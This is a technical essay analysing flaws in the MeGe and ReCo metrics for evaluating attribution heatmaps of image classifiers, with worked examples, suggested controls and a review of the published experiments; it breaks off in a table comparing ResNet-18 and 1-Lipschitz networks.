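If one heatmap gives five pixels scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and a second gives the same pixels 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.1, the first two pixels swap ranks and so do the last two. Four ranks differ by one, so $\sum r_i^2 = 4$, $\rho = 0.8$ and the distance is 0.2. The second heatmap's lower overall scores don't affect the distance. Ignoring the size of the scores is sensible when comparing separately trained networks, because their gradients may differ in size for reasons unrelated to which features the networks use.

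The absolute value is harder to defend, because it makes the measure treat two explanations with opposite rankings as identical. If the second heatmap ranks the five pixels in exactly the reverse order of the first, then $\rho = -1$, $|\rho| = 1$ and the distance is 0. This would happen if the seen predictor relied most on the panda's eyes and least on the sky, and the unseen predictor ranked all five pixels in reverse.

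| Rank correlation $\rho$ | Score with $d = 1 - \lvert\rho\rvert$ | Score with $d = 1 - \rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.6 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

In $S^{=}$, both heatmaps explain the same correct class, and a higher score means more important in both. The sign of an attribution is therefore not arbitrary, and a heatmap and its negative mean different things, which rules out one possible justification for the absolute value. Full reversals are probably rare among networks trained on mostly the same data, and it is hard to see how one would arise for methods such as Saliency. Still, dropping the absolute value would have no drawback and would remove the problem.

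A less obvious weakness is that rank correlation weights every pixel equally, including the great majority that hardly matter. Suppose a heatmap has 100 pixels and the top five cover the eyes. If the unseen predictor keeps those five on top in the same order but shuffles the other 95 at random, the correlation is only about 0.14 and the score is 0.54. If the five eye pixels instead swap places with five from the middle of the ranking, 48 ranks below, and the other 90 stay put, the correlation is 0.86 and the score is 0.88. The score is therefore much higher for the change that replaced the main evidence than for the one that left it intact. How often this happens depends on how stable the order of the unimportant pixels is, and in noisy gradient maps it probably isn't stable at all.

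### The alternatives and the tests

Fel and colleagues considered five other distances. The $\ell_1$ distance sums the absolute pixel-by-pixel differences between two heatmaps, while $\ell_2$ takes the square root of the summed squares, so a few large differences dominate it. Both depend on the scale of the scores, so heatmaps from different networks need rescaling first. The Dice score measures the overlap between two highlighted regions as twice their shared area divided by the sum of their areas, which requires a cutoff for what counts as highlighted. SSIM, short for structural similarity, comes from research on image quality and compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in small windows. The Wasserstein distance treats each heatmap as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance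 it moves.

They tested all six in two ways. In the first test, they drew a map of 32 by 32 pixels with one point of interest in the left corner and moved the point toward the right corner in 100 steps. At each step they measured the distance to the starting map. This distance should grow as the point moves away. In the second test, they added increasing amounts of random noise to an image, with 50 repetitions at each level. The distance should grow with the noise.

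All six measures passed both tests, although SSIM and $\ell_2$ varied more between repetitions of the noise test, so passing the tests wasn't a reason to prefer the rank correlation. Fel and colleagues say they chose it to stay in line with earlier work, and because the Dice score was unstable when the highlighted areas were small and the Wasserstein distance took a lot of computation.

Neither test includes a reversed heatmap, so neither could have revealed the problem with the absolute value. The tests also don't check whether a distance responds more to a change in the important pixels than to a reshuffling of the rest. In the 100-pixel example, a Dice score on the top five pixels gives the sensible answer in both cases, with complete overlap in the first and none in the second. The Dice score's instability with small regions is a drawback, but a correlation that gives the top ranks more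 weight might avoid both problems.

### Heatmaps that agree for unrelated reasons

Two features of attribution methods raise MeGe without making any explanation more general.

Grad-CAM's heatmap for ResNet-50 is a coarse 7 by 7 grid in which each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the photograph. If the panda's eye and ear fall within the same cell, a predictor that switches from relying on the eye to relying on the ear may leave the heatmap unchanged, whereas a finer heatmap would reveal the switch.

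Coarse maps also average away noise. Suppose that two gradient maps share a faint signal that is constant within each cell, and that each adds independent noise with nine times the signal's variance. The ordinary correlation between their pixels is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. Averaging both maps over cells of 1,024 pixels leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by 1,024, so the correlation rises to about 0.99. If these values are used in place of the rank correlation, the score rises from 0.53 to 0.99, although the two networks are unchanged.

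Some of this gain is real, because the same regions matter in all the networks in the example, and a coarse map does not show anything smaller. But comparing Grad-CAM with Saliency at their usual resolutions partly measures the difference in resolution. A fairer comparison would first reduce all the heatmaps to the same grid.

A small part of the gain is due to chance. The average absolute correlation between two unrelated rankings of $n$ independent values is roughly $0.8/\sqrt{n-1}$. That is 0.02 for a map of 1,024 pixels, about 0.12 for a 7 by 7 grid, and 0.21 for a 4 by 4 grid, so unrelated maps score about 0.51, 0.53 and 0.56. Stretching the grid to the size of the photograph doesn't reduce the chance correlation, because it adds pixels but no independent values.

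The other feature is multiplication by the input, which Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients both use. Fel and colleagues noticed its effect on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothes. Multiplying by the input sets the scores of black pixels to zero, which makes any two heatmaps more similar.

A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels is black and the scores of all other pixels are positive. The black pixels then tie for last place in both heatmaps. Suppose further that the two networks disagree completely about the garment, so that the order of the remaining pixels in one heatmap is unrelated to their order in the other. The two groups of pixels still differ in average rank, and they differ in the same way in both heatmaps. Dividing the variance that comes from this shared difference by the total variance of the ranks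 gives

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

With a quarter of the pixels black, $\rho$ is 0.57, which gives a score of 0.70. With half black, $\rho$ is 0.86 and the score is 0.88. Fel and colleagues report about 0.90 for both methods on Fashion-MNIST. Predictors that share only a black background could score nearly as high.

The calculation fits the paper's version of Gradient × Input, which multiplies the pixel by the absolute gradient and so never gives a negative score. The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients keeps the sign. If negative and positive scores were equally common, the black pixels would fall in the middle of the ranking, and the background would add nothing to the correlation. Perhaps the networks' attributions on the clothes were in fact similar, or perhaps the computation dropped the signs before ranking the pixels.

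The effect is weaker but still present on photographs without black areas. Both heatmaps include the photograph's brightness as a factor, so bright pixels tend to rank high in both. One could test for this by randomly shuffling the gradients within each image, multiplying them by the image as usual and recomputing MeGe. Any remaining similarity must come from the image.

### Scores below the possible minimum

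The distance $1 - |\rho|$ lies between 0 and 1, so its mean does too, and MeGe can't fall below $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. But for CIFAR-10, Fel and colleagues report a MeGe of 0.46 for SmoothGrad and 0.45 for Saliency, which imply mean distances of about 1.17 and 1.22. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, five of the seven attribution methods also score below 0.5, with RISE the lowest at 0.39.

The computation may have left out the absolute value, but that would not explain every score. The distance would then be $1 - \rho$, which reaches its maximum of 2 when two heatmaps have exactly opposite rankings, so MeGe could fall only to 0.33. Saliency has a MeGe of 0.30 on Fashion-MNIST, which requires a mean distance of about 2.3.

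So the scores must come from a different distance, a rescaled one, or a different scoring formula. The $\ell_1$ distance is a candidate, since it was the only one of the six to exceed 1 in the moving-point test, but this is a guess. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and the published version has the same low scores.

The software's documentation doesn't settle the matter either. DEEL, the French research project within which Fel and colleagues did this work, has a code library for attribution methods called Xplique. DEEL's *API*, the documentation page for Xplique's metrics, lists MeGe as available under the old heading of "representativity". It gives no formula, though DEEL promises documentation soon. The page divides the main metrics into those that need only the finished heatmaps and those that also need the attribution method. Both kinds work on a single trained model. MeGe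 needs several models and a record of which examples each was trained on, so it fits neither group, and DEEL put it under "Other Metrics".

The discrepancy limits how the published numbers can be used. Under the stated distance, a MeGe of 0.72 would mean an average absolute rank correlation of 0.61, but there is no way to know whether that conversion applies to the published scores. Ranking methods or models within one table is safer, provided that the same distance was used for every entry. Anyone who recomputes MeGe with $1 - |\rho|$ shouldn't expect to match the published values. It would help if new studies reported the mean distance alongside the score.

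### How far five folds are from leaving one out

With 50,000 training images, each of the five folds contains 10,000. The predictors $f_2$ and $f_5$ each train on 40,000 images and have 30,000 in common, so a quarter of each one's training data is absent from the other's. The strict removal test, by contrast, compares two training sets that differ by a single image.

More folds bring the procedure closer to the strict test, at a price:

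| Folds | Training runs | Share of the data each predictor uses | Part of its training data that another predictor lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 80% | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 11% |
| 50 | 50 | 98% | 2% |

Even with as many folds as photographs, the match isn't exact. Every predictor is then trained without one photograph, so the training sets in a pair differ by two photographs, one missing from each. The procedure never trains a predictor on the complete data set, even though people would normally use that predictor and want it explained.

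A distance between the panda's heatmaps from $f_2$ and $f_5$ can have several causes. One training set lacks the panda photograph and the 9,999 other images in its fold, the other lacks a different 10,000 images, and both runs have training noise. The removal effect is only the part caused by the panda photograph's absence, and in a large data set it may be by far the smallest part.

This makes a low MeGe hard to interpret. It may mean that explanations depend on individual photographs, but networks that never memorized anything could also have a low MeGe if their heatmaps vary a lot from run to run. A high MeGe is more informative, because it means the heatmaps stayed similar despite all these differences.

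Even so, we can infer little from a high score about how many photographs support a pattern. Suppose that the panda photograph and nine others share some unusual feature. The unseen predictor is trained without the panda photograph, and since the folds are random, each of the nine others is also missing from its training data with a probability of about one in five. On average, it is trained on about seven of the nine. A seen predictor is also trained on about seven of them, plus the panda photograph, so the average difference in support is one photograph, as in the strict test. A pattern with only a handful of supporting examples can therefore survive in both predictors, even though each is trained without 20% of the data.

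### A control that needs no further training

The five predictors can be used to separate the effect of the photograph from everything else. The control described here is a suggestion, not part of Fel and colleagues' procedure.

The panda photograph lies in fold 2, so $f_1$, $f_3$, $f_4$ and $f_5$ were all trained on it. Any two of these models, say $f_1$ and $f_3$, still had separate random training runs, and each was trained on 10,000 images that the other lacks. The same is true of $f_2$ and $f_5$, but there the panda photograph is one of the images that only $f_5$ has. The distance between heatmaps in a seen-seen pair is therefore a baseline for the distance in a seen-unseen pair, where only one model was trained on the photograph.

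MeGe leaves out pairs of predictors that both trained on the image, because their explanations may agree trivially. A control, though, would look for that agreement. If the four predictors that trained on an image have all memorized the same scratch in its corner, their heatmaps will resemble each other and differ from that of the predictor that didn't train on it.

Each photograph has four seen-unseen pairs and six seen-seen pairs. For an example in fold $i$, the quantity of interest is the difference between the two averages:

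$$\mathrm{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j \neq i} \delta_x^{(i,j)} \;-\; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\substack{j < l \\ j,\,l \neq i}} \delta_x^{(j,l)}$$

If the seen-unseen distances average 0.40 across a data set, MeGe is 0.71 whatever the seen-seen distances are. Suppose the seen-seen distances average 0.38. The gap is then only 0.02, so nearly all of the variation comes from chance and from the other data, and the explanations hardly depend on whether a network was trained on the example. If the seen-seen distances average 0.15 instead, the gap is 0.25, and whether a network was trained on the example matters a great deal.

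For one choice of distance, the gap has an exact meaning. Treat the heatmap of a seen predictor as an average seen heatmap $\mu_s$ plus a random deviation, and the heatmap of an unseen predictor as an average unseen heatmap $\mu_u$ plus a random deviation. If the deviations are equally large in both cases and equally correlated within every pair, then with squared $\ell_2$ distances they cancel, and what remains on average is

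$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{gap}(x)] = \|\mu_s - \mu_u\|^2$$

This is the square of how far the average heatmap moves when the example is left out. With $1 - |\rho|$, the cancellation is only approximate. It also fails if heatmaps vary more when the example is unseen than when it is seen, because the gap then includes the extra variation. Removing the example would also have caused that variation, but it would mean that the heatmap became less certain, not that its average moved.

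The gap also corrects for much of the similarity that comes from coarse grids and black backgrounds, since these affect both kinds of pair, but the correction is incomplete. If half the image is black, Gradient × Input heatmaps with unrelated garment scores are only 0.14 apart, so the gap for such heatmaps will usually be small.

A comparison by rank avoids this problem by identifying, for each photograph, the predictor whose heatmap has the largest average distance to the other four. If training on a photograph has no effect on its heatmap, the predictor that was not trained on it is as likely as any other to be the odd one out, so this should happen in about 20% of cases. This holds even if one predictor is the odd one out for nearly every photograph, because only a fifth of the photographs were left out of its training. A share of 22% would suggest a weak dependence on the explained example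 and 60% a strong one, regardless of the distance measure or heatmap resolution.

Both versions should include only photographs that all five predictors label correctly. Otherwise, the seen-seen pairs would include some photographs that the unseen predictor gets wrong, and the two averages would cover different sets of photographs. This restriction slightly increases the bias toward stable heatmaps, because five predictors must label each photograph correctly instead of two.

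The control adds only six comparisons per photograph and no further training, because the algorithm already computes a heatmap of every example with every predictor. The weak point is that all the comparisons, however many thousands, rest on the same five networks, so error bars that treat the photographs as independent would be too narrow. Repeating the whole procedure with a new random split would show how much the gap varies, but would require training five more networks.

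## The consistency score: do explanations differ when predictions differ?

An attribution method that doesn't use the predictor can still get a perfect MeGe. An edge detector, for example, traces the panda's outline the same way whichever network made the prediction. The distances between its heatmaps are all zero, so MeGe is 1, although the heatmaps contain no information about any network. MeGe only measures whether heatmaps stay the same when they should, so a separate score is needed to measure whether they change when predictions differ.

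Fel and Vigouroux's second score, ReCo, measures whether two heatmaps of the same image are further apart when the predictors contradict each other. ReCo needs no extra training because it uses the distances from the five-fold procedure, those in $S^{=}$, where both predictors are right, and those in $S^{\neq}$, where only one is.

### From a rule to a score

ReCo rests on the idea that one explanation can't justify two opposite decisions. For two predictors trained on the same task, the rule is

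$$f_i(x) \neq f_j(x) \;\Longrightarrow\; \Phi(f_i,x) \neq \Phi(f_j,x)$$

This differs considerably from the definition of consistency that Fel and Vigouroux started with, which is the extent to which different models trained on the same task give the same explanations. The edge detector would be perfectly consistent under that definition.

The rule is too easy to satisfy if taken literally, because two separately trained networks almost never produce exactly the same heatmap. ReCo therefore compares the two sets of distances with each other, searching for a threshold with the agreeing distances below it and the contradicting distances above it.

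Fel and Vigouroux decided against measuring the difference between the two sets with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence or the Wasserstein distance, because which set has the larger distances matters more than how far apart the sets are. The KL divergence compares two histograms bin by bin, so flipping both from left to right leaves it unchanged, even though this reverses which set has the larger distances. The Wasserstein distance also stays the same when the sets trade places. If the agreeing distances are 0.2 and 0.3 and the contradicting ones are 0.6 and 0.7, it equals 0.4. It is still 0.4 if the values are swapped, so that heatmaps are closer when predictors contradict each other. A signed measure, such as the mean contradicting distance minus the mean agreeing distance, doesn't have this problem.

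### The printed formula

The final version of the paper defines ReCo as

$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma \in S}\; \mathrm{TPR}(\gamma) + \mathrm{TNR}(\gamma) - 1$$

where $S$ contains all the distances from both sets, and

$$\mathrm{TPR}(\gamma) = \frac{|\{\delta \in S^{=} : \delta \le \gamma\}|}{|\{\delta \in S : \delta \le \gamma\}|}, \qquad \mathrm{TNR}(\gamma) = \frac{|\{\delta \in S^{\neq} : \delta > \gamma\}|}{|\{\delta \in S : \delta > \gamma\}|}$$

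TPR and TNR stand for true positive rate and true negative rate, but these fractions are something else. In medicine, the true positive rate of a test is the share of sick people who test positive. The share of people with positive results who are sick is the test's positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is. The printed fractions are predictive values, because they divide by all the distances on one side of the threshold. True rates would divide by the size of each set:

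$$\mathrm{TPR}(\gamma) = \frac{|\{\delta \in S^{=} : \delta \le \gamma\}|}{|S^{=}|}, \qquad \mathrm{TNR}(\gamma) = \frac{|\{\delta \in S^{\neq} : \delta > \gamma\}|}{|S^{\neq}|}$$

Suppose that the agreeing pairs have distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and the contradicting pairs have distances of 0.5 and 0.7. Each version gives a value of TPR + TNR − 1 at every threshold:

| Threshold | Printed formula | True rates |
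|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | undefined | 0.00 |

The printed formula gives a ReCo of 0.80, at a threshold of 0.6, while the true rates give 0.75, at a different threshold. Four of the five distances up to 0.6 come from agreeing pairs, and the only distance above it comes from a contradicting pair, so the printed formula gives 0.8 + 1 − 1. The true rates give a lower score at 0.6 because half of the contradicting pairs are on the wrong side of it. At 0.7, no distances lie above the threshold, so the printed TNR is zero divided by zero.

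Fel and Vigouroux probably intended the true rates. They describe ReCo as the maximal balanced accuracy, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two true rates. They also say that a score of 0 means complete inconsistency. The score can't fall below 0 with true rates, but the printed formula gives −0.67 for the example in which the two sets trade places. They also say that these rates make the measure independent of the predictor's accuracy, which is correct only for the true rates.

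The two versions are related by a simple formula. Let $p$ be the share of all pairs that contradict each other and $q$ the share of all distances that lie above the threshold. Then

$$\text{printed value} = \text{true value} \times \frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

When $q$ is close to 0 or 1, the denominator is tiny and the printed value can be many times the true one. ReCo is the maximum over all thresholds, so it will often come from one of these extreme ones.

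### How one distance can produce a high score

Suppose there are 90 agreeing and 10 contradicting distances, and that they carry no information about whether the predictors agree. The largest of the 100 distances then has a one in ten chance of being a contradicting one. If it is, set the threshold just below it, at the second-largest distance. Of the 99 distances up to the threshold, 90 are agreeing, and the only distance above it is contradicting, so the printed formula gives

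$$\frac{90}{99} + \frac{1}{1} - 1 \approx 0.91$$

ReCo is therefore at least 0.91, which looks like excellent consistency. The true rates at the same threshold give $1 + 1/10 - 1 = 0.10$.

The printed score can reach 0.41 even if the largest distance isn't a contradicting one. It is at least 0.41 if, at any point when counting down from the largest distance, contradicting distances make up at least half of those counted. When the order is random, the chance of this is exactly 20%, by the ballot theorem, a classical result about the order in which votes are counted.

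A bigger data set doesn't fix the printed score. With 9,000 agreeing and 1,000 contradicting distances, the largest distance still has a one in ten chance of being a contradicting one, and the printed score is then at least 0.90. With true rates, the score at that threshold is 0.001. A score based on true rates is also biased upward, because taking the maximum over thresholds favors chance differences. On uninformative distances it averages about 0.2 in the smaller case and about 0.02 in the larger one.

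The printed score also depends on how often the predictors are right. Suppose that heatmaps are either "near" or "far", with only these two distances possible, and that 80% of contradicting pairs and 20% of agreeing pairs are far. The true rates give 0.60 whatever the accuracy. Suppose also that the seen predictor is always right, so that a pair contradicts itself exactly when the unseen predictor is wrong. The accuracies below are roughly those of the networks in the paper:

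| Data set | Accuracy of the unseen predictor | Printed formula | True rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | 88% | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| EuroSAT | 95% | 0.16 | 0.60 |

The heatmaps behave identically on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, but the printed scores make explanations look nearly three times as consistent on CIFAR-10. Comparisons between well-trained and deliberately damaged networks have the same problem, because damage changes accuracy as well as heatmaps.

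The printed TNR is undefined for the edge detector, because all its distances are zero, so the only possible threshold is zero and no distance lies above it. If a tenth of the pairs contradict each other, software that replaces the undefined value with 1 would give the edge detector a ReCo of 0.9, while software that replaces it with 0 would give −0.1. With true rates the score is 0, as it should be.

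Even with true rates, ReCo depends only on the order of the distances. If every distance is 0.001 when predictions agree and 0.002 when they contradict, ReCo is 1 and MeGe is 0.999. An attribution method that returned an edge map with a barely visible trace of the predictor could get both scores. Reporting the mean distance in each set would reveal this.

Fel and Vigouroux describe a variant that averages TPR + TNR − 1 over all thresholds instead of taking the maximum, and report similar results. Averaging reduces the effect of one extreme distance. But with the printed fractions, the average has a different scale, and 90 agreeing distances that all lie below 10 contradicting ones would score only about 0.32.

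The standard area under the ROC curve would be a better choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen contradicting distance is larger than a randomly chosen agreeing one. In the six-distance example, the contradicting distance is larger in seven of the eight combinations, so the area is 0.875. The area doesn't depend on the share of contradicting pairs, and one extreme distance has little effect on it.

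### Which formula the published scores used

Public documentation doesn't specify which version the software computes. Xplique's package page, *Explanations toolbox for Tensorflow 2*, lists ReCo as an available measure of consistency but gives no formula. DEEL's page on metrics mentions MeGe but not ReCo. A user can find out by testing the software with seven agreeing distances of 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8, and two contradicting distances of 0.1 and 0.9. The score is 0.88 with the printed formula and 0.50 with the true rates.

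On CIFAR-10, the published ReCo scores are 0.15 for Saliency and SmoothGrad, 0.11 for Integrated Gradients and 0.09 for Gradient × Input. Under the printed formula, if the smallest distance belongs to an agreeing pair, a threshold at that distance gives a score of at least $p$, the share of contradicting pairs. The unseen predictors were wrong on about 22% of images, so if the seen predictors were right on nearly all of their training images, $p$ would be about 0.22, which is higher than all four published scores.

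All four scores are lower than that. Either the smallest distance came from a contradicting pair for all four methods, or the seen predictors often misclassified their own training images, or the experiments didn't use the formula as printed. The last seems most likely. For example, the code may have used true rates or tried only a limited set of thresholds. But the paper doesn't report the networks' training accuracy, so this is far from certain.

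### Two predictors that look at the same place

Even with the formula corrected, the rule behind it may be wrong. For example, a badly written digit could be a 3 or an 8, depending on whether its strokes close on the left side. If one network classifies the strokes as closed and predicts 8, while another classifies them as open and predicts 3, faithful heatmaps for both should highlight the left side. ReCo counts this similarity as inconsistency.

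The two networks have different reasons, but a heatmap doesn't show the difference. Fel's thesis considers a similar hypothesis, that attribution methods are insufficient because they show where a model looks but not what it perceives. The rule would be more convincing for explanations that also include what the model perceives, such as "a closed loop on the left".

The problem also arises without ambiguous pictures, as a linear example shows. Suppose one predictor scores the positive class as $\sum_i w_i x_i$, another scores it as $-\sum_i w_i x_i$, and each scores the negative class as the negative of its positive score. The two predict opposite classes on every input with a nonzero score, but their saliency heatmaps are identical because saliency ignores signs.

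Gradient × Input does no better, even with signs kept. If both heatmaps explain the positive class, the attributions are $w_i x_i$ and $-w_i x_i$. Their rankings are exactly opposite, so $\rho = -1$, but the absolute value makes the distance $1 - |\rho|$ zero. If each heatmap explains the class that its own predictor chose, both attributions are $w_i x_i$ and the distance is again zero. The absolute value does more harm in ReCo than in MeGe because contradicting predictors are the most likely to use the same features in opposite ways.

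The choice of class can also raise ReCo. In the 2020 version, Fel and Vigouroux define an explanation as the relevance of each feature to the predicted class, so in a contradicting pair, one heatmap may be for "panda" and the other for "bear". A single network can give different heatmaps for these two classes, so some of the distance between the heatmaps may not come from differences between the networks. DEEL lists a separate check that changes the target class at random and tests whether the explanation changes. A useful baseline for ReCo would be the distance between one network's panda heatmap and its bear heatmap.

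### Comparing pairs on the same photograph

The distances in $S^{=}$ mostly come from different photographs than those in $S^{\neq}$. A photograph contributes to both sets only if the predictor that did not train on it is right about it and, among the predictors that did, at least one is right and another is wrong.

This matters because some photographs are harder to classify than others, and that alone could make ReCo high. A clear picture of a panda may give similar heatmaps in every network, while a dark, cluttered picture may give dissimilar heatmaps even when the networks agree on the label. The networks also disagree about the label more often on the cluttered picture.

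Memorization adds to the problem because predictors are usually more accurate on their own training examples. In most contradicting pairs, the predictor trained on the example will therefore be right and the one trained without it will be wrong. A large distance between their heatmaps could come from the missing example, the different predicted labels, or both.

ReCo's rule about contradictory predictions applies to any two predictors, so neither needs to have trained on the photograph. Researchers could compute ReCo on test photographs that none of the five networks trained on. Suppose three networks correctly label a test photograph "panda" and two label it "bear". Six pairs then contradict each other and three pairs agree on "panda". The two "bear" networks also agree, but the original procedure would drop that pair because both are wrong. For each photograph, researchers could subtract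 the mean distance between heatmaps in agreeing pairs from the mean distance in contradicting pairs. If heatmaps don't depend on the label, this difference should average about zero across photographs. The comparison uses only photographs on which the networks disagree, but it holds the photograph's difficulty constant and removes any effect of having trained on it.

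## What the five-fold experiments found

Fel and colleagues ran the five-fold procedure on four labelled image datasets. They first damaged networks on purpose to check that the MeGe and ReCo scores would fall, then used the scores to compare attribution methods and kinds of network.

The images came from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, EuroSAT and 50 randomly chosen classes of ImageNet. The ImageNet predictors were ResNet-50 networks, and the others were versions of ResNet-18, a shallower network of the same family. The experiments included the seven attribution methods and a control that gave pixels random scores.

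Fel reports 175 predictors in the damage experiments. Each dataset needs 35, with five undamaged and five at each of six levels of damage. Four datasets would account for only 140, so the count probably includes CIFAR-100, a fifth dataset that appears in an earlier version of the paper. Each score still rests on only five networks, and the tables have no error bars, so small differences between scores mean little.

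### Damaging the networks on purpose

Fel and colleagues damaged networks in two ways. They added random noise to 5%, 10% or 30% of a trained network's weights, an idea they took from a 2018 test by Julius Adebayo and colleagues of whether heatmaps depend on the network at all. They also trained networks on data in which 5%, 10% or 30% of the labels were wrong. MeGe and ReCo fell for every attribution method as the damage increased, and every method scored above the random control. Fidelity, which they measured on ImageNet, hardly changed.

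Fel concludes that the fidelity measure fails this check. But one should expect fidelity to stay steady, because a heatmap can describe a damaged network's behavior as accurately as an undamaged one's.

The fall in MeGe shows that the heatmaps depend on the networks' weights. It is much weaker evidence that MeGe measures generality, because independent noise makes any two heatmaps that depend on the weights less alike. Suppose two linear predictors, whose gradient heatmaps are simply their weights, have heatmaps with a correlation of 0.6. Adding independent noise with the same variance as the weights lowers the correlation to 0.3. If MeGe is computed from this correlation instead of the rank correlation, it falls from 0.71 to 0.59. If both predictors instead receive exactly the same noise, each is damaged as much as before, but the correlation rises to 0.8 and MeGe to 0.83. In deep networks,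 the same noise in the weights might affect each heatmap differently, so MeGe might not rise. But the example shows that MeGe responds to differences between networks, whatever their cause.

The noise was also strong. Fel and colleagues drew it from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the weights in the deepest layers of a network this size typically start training with a standard deviation of about 0.03. By a rough calculation, noise on 5% of such weights adds about 14 times as much variance to a layer's output as the original weights produce. Heatmaps from five networks in that state would be unlikely to agree.

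A network can usually fit a wrong label only by memorizing it, which could make wrong labels a better test if MeGe did not leave out the memorized images. Suppose a panda photograph is labeled "truck". A seen predictor that has memorized the photograph outputs "truck", while the unseen predictor outputs "panda". Only one of them can be right, so the distance between their heatmaps goes into $S^{\neq}$, which MeGe does not use. The fall in MeGe must therefore come from other images, whose heatmaps changed because the wrong labels made the networks worse in general.

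Fel calls passing the check "necessary but not sufficient" for a measure of generalizability or consistency, which seems right. A more direct check would be to vary the number of training images that contain an artificial pattern, from one to several hundred, and measure whether MeGe for those images rises as that number increases.

### Which attribution methods scored well

On CIFAR-10, the undamaged networks gave these scores:

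| Attribution method | Fidelity (μF) | MeGe | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE describe these networks far better than the other four methods. Those four have such low fidelity that their MeGe scores are hard to use. Ranking the methods by MeGe alone would put Integrated Gradients just above RISE, even though Integrated Gradients has a fidelity of 0.11 and RISE has 0.84.

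In this table, ReCo adds little information beyond the fidelity score. The two measures rank the seven methods in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, and only Grad-CAM++ and RISE swap places. Fel and colleagues stress that fidelity is independent of the quality of the explanations, and their damage experiments support this for changes to the network. But someone choosing between attribution methods on one kind of network would have reached nearly the same ranking from fidelity alone.

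The coarse grids of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ may explain part of their lead in MeGe. They can't explain all of it, because RISE also builds its masks on a small grid and enlarges them, yet its MeGe is only 0.57.

The earlier version of the paper also measured input stability on CIFAR-10, by altering each image slightly and recording how much its heatmap changed. The average change was 2.389 for Saliency and 0.024 for SmoothGrad, about a hundred times smaller. But SmoothGrad's MeGe was only 0.01 higher than Saliency's, and their ReCo scores were nearly equal. SmoothGrad's averaging cancels most of the effect of a slight change to the image, but removes much less of the difference between separately trained networks. This comparison is the clearest evidence in these experiments that input stability and stability under retraining are different properties.

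The scores on the other datasets show how much the ranking depends on the images:

| Attribution method | EuroSAT MeGe | EuroSAT ReCo | Fashion-MNIST MeGe | Fashion-MNIST ReCo | ImageNet ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
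| Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| RISE | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

On Fashion-MNIST, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients have the highest MeGe scores. Fel calls these scores "artificially better" because both methods multiply by the input. The EuroSAT scores fit this explanation. EuroSAT's satellite photographs lack the large black backgrounds of Fashion-MNIST images, and the two methods do no better on them than Saliency.

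On ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the highest fidelity, at 0.69, but its MeGe was only 0.34, less than half its MeGe on CIFAR-10. RISE also had good fidelity and a much higher ReCo than Grad-CAM, so Fel prefers RISE there. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM had the higher ReCo. Fel recommends Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE overall but advises choosing a method separately for each network and dataset. The fidelity scores support excluding the other four methods on CIFAR-10, but with only five networks per dataset, the order of the remaining three is uncertain.

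### Networks with a limited slope

The most striking result concerns the networks themselves. A function $f$ is $k$-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs,

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \le k\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

In a 1-Lipschitz network, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.1. This also limits the length of each class score's gradient to 1. An ordinary network has no such limit. If each of ten layers can double a small difference, the whole network can multiply it by up to 1,024. To prevent this, builders of 1-Lipschitz networks limit how much each layer can stretch a difference, for example by dividing the layer's weights by its largest stretching factor.

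The constraint makes a network provably robust to small changes in the input. If every class score is 1-Lipschitz, each unit of change in the input can reduce the winning class's lead by at most 2. With a lead of 0.4, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the label.

Fel and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 and compared them with the ResNet-18 networks. Both kinds classified 78% of the test images correctly, plus or minus 4 percentage points.

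| Attribution method | MeGe, ResNet-18 | MeGe, 1-Lipschitz | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
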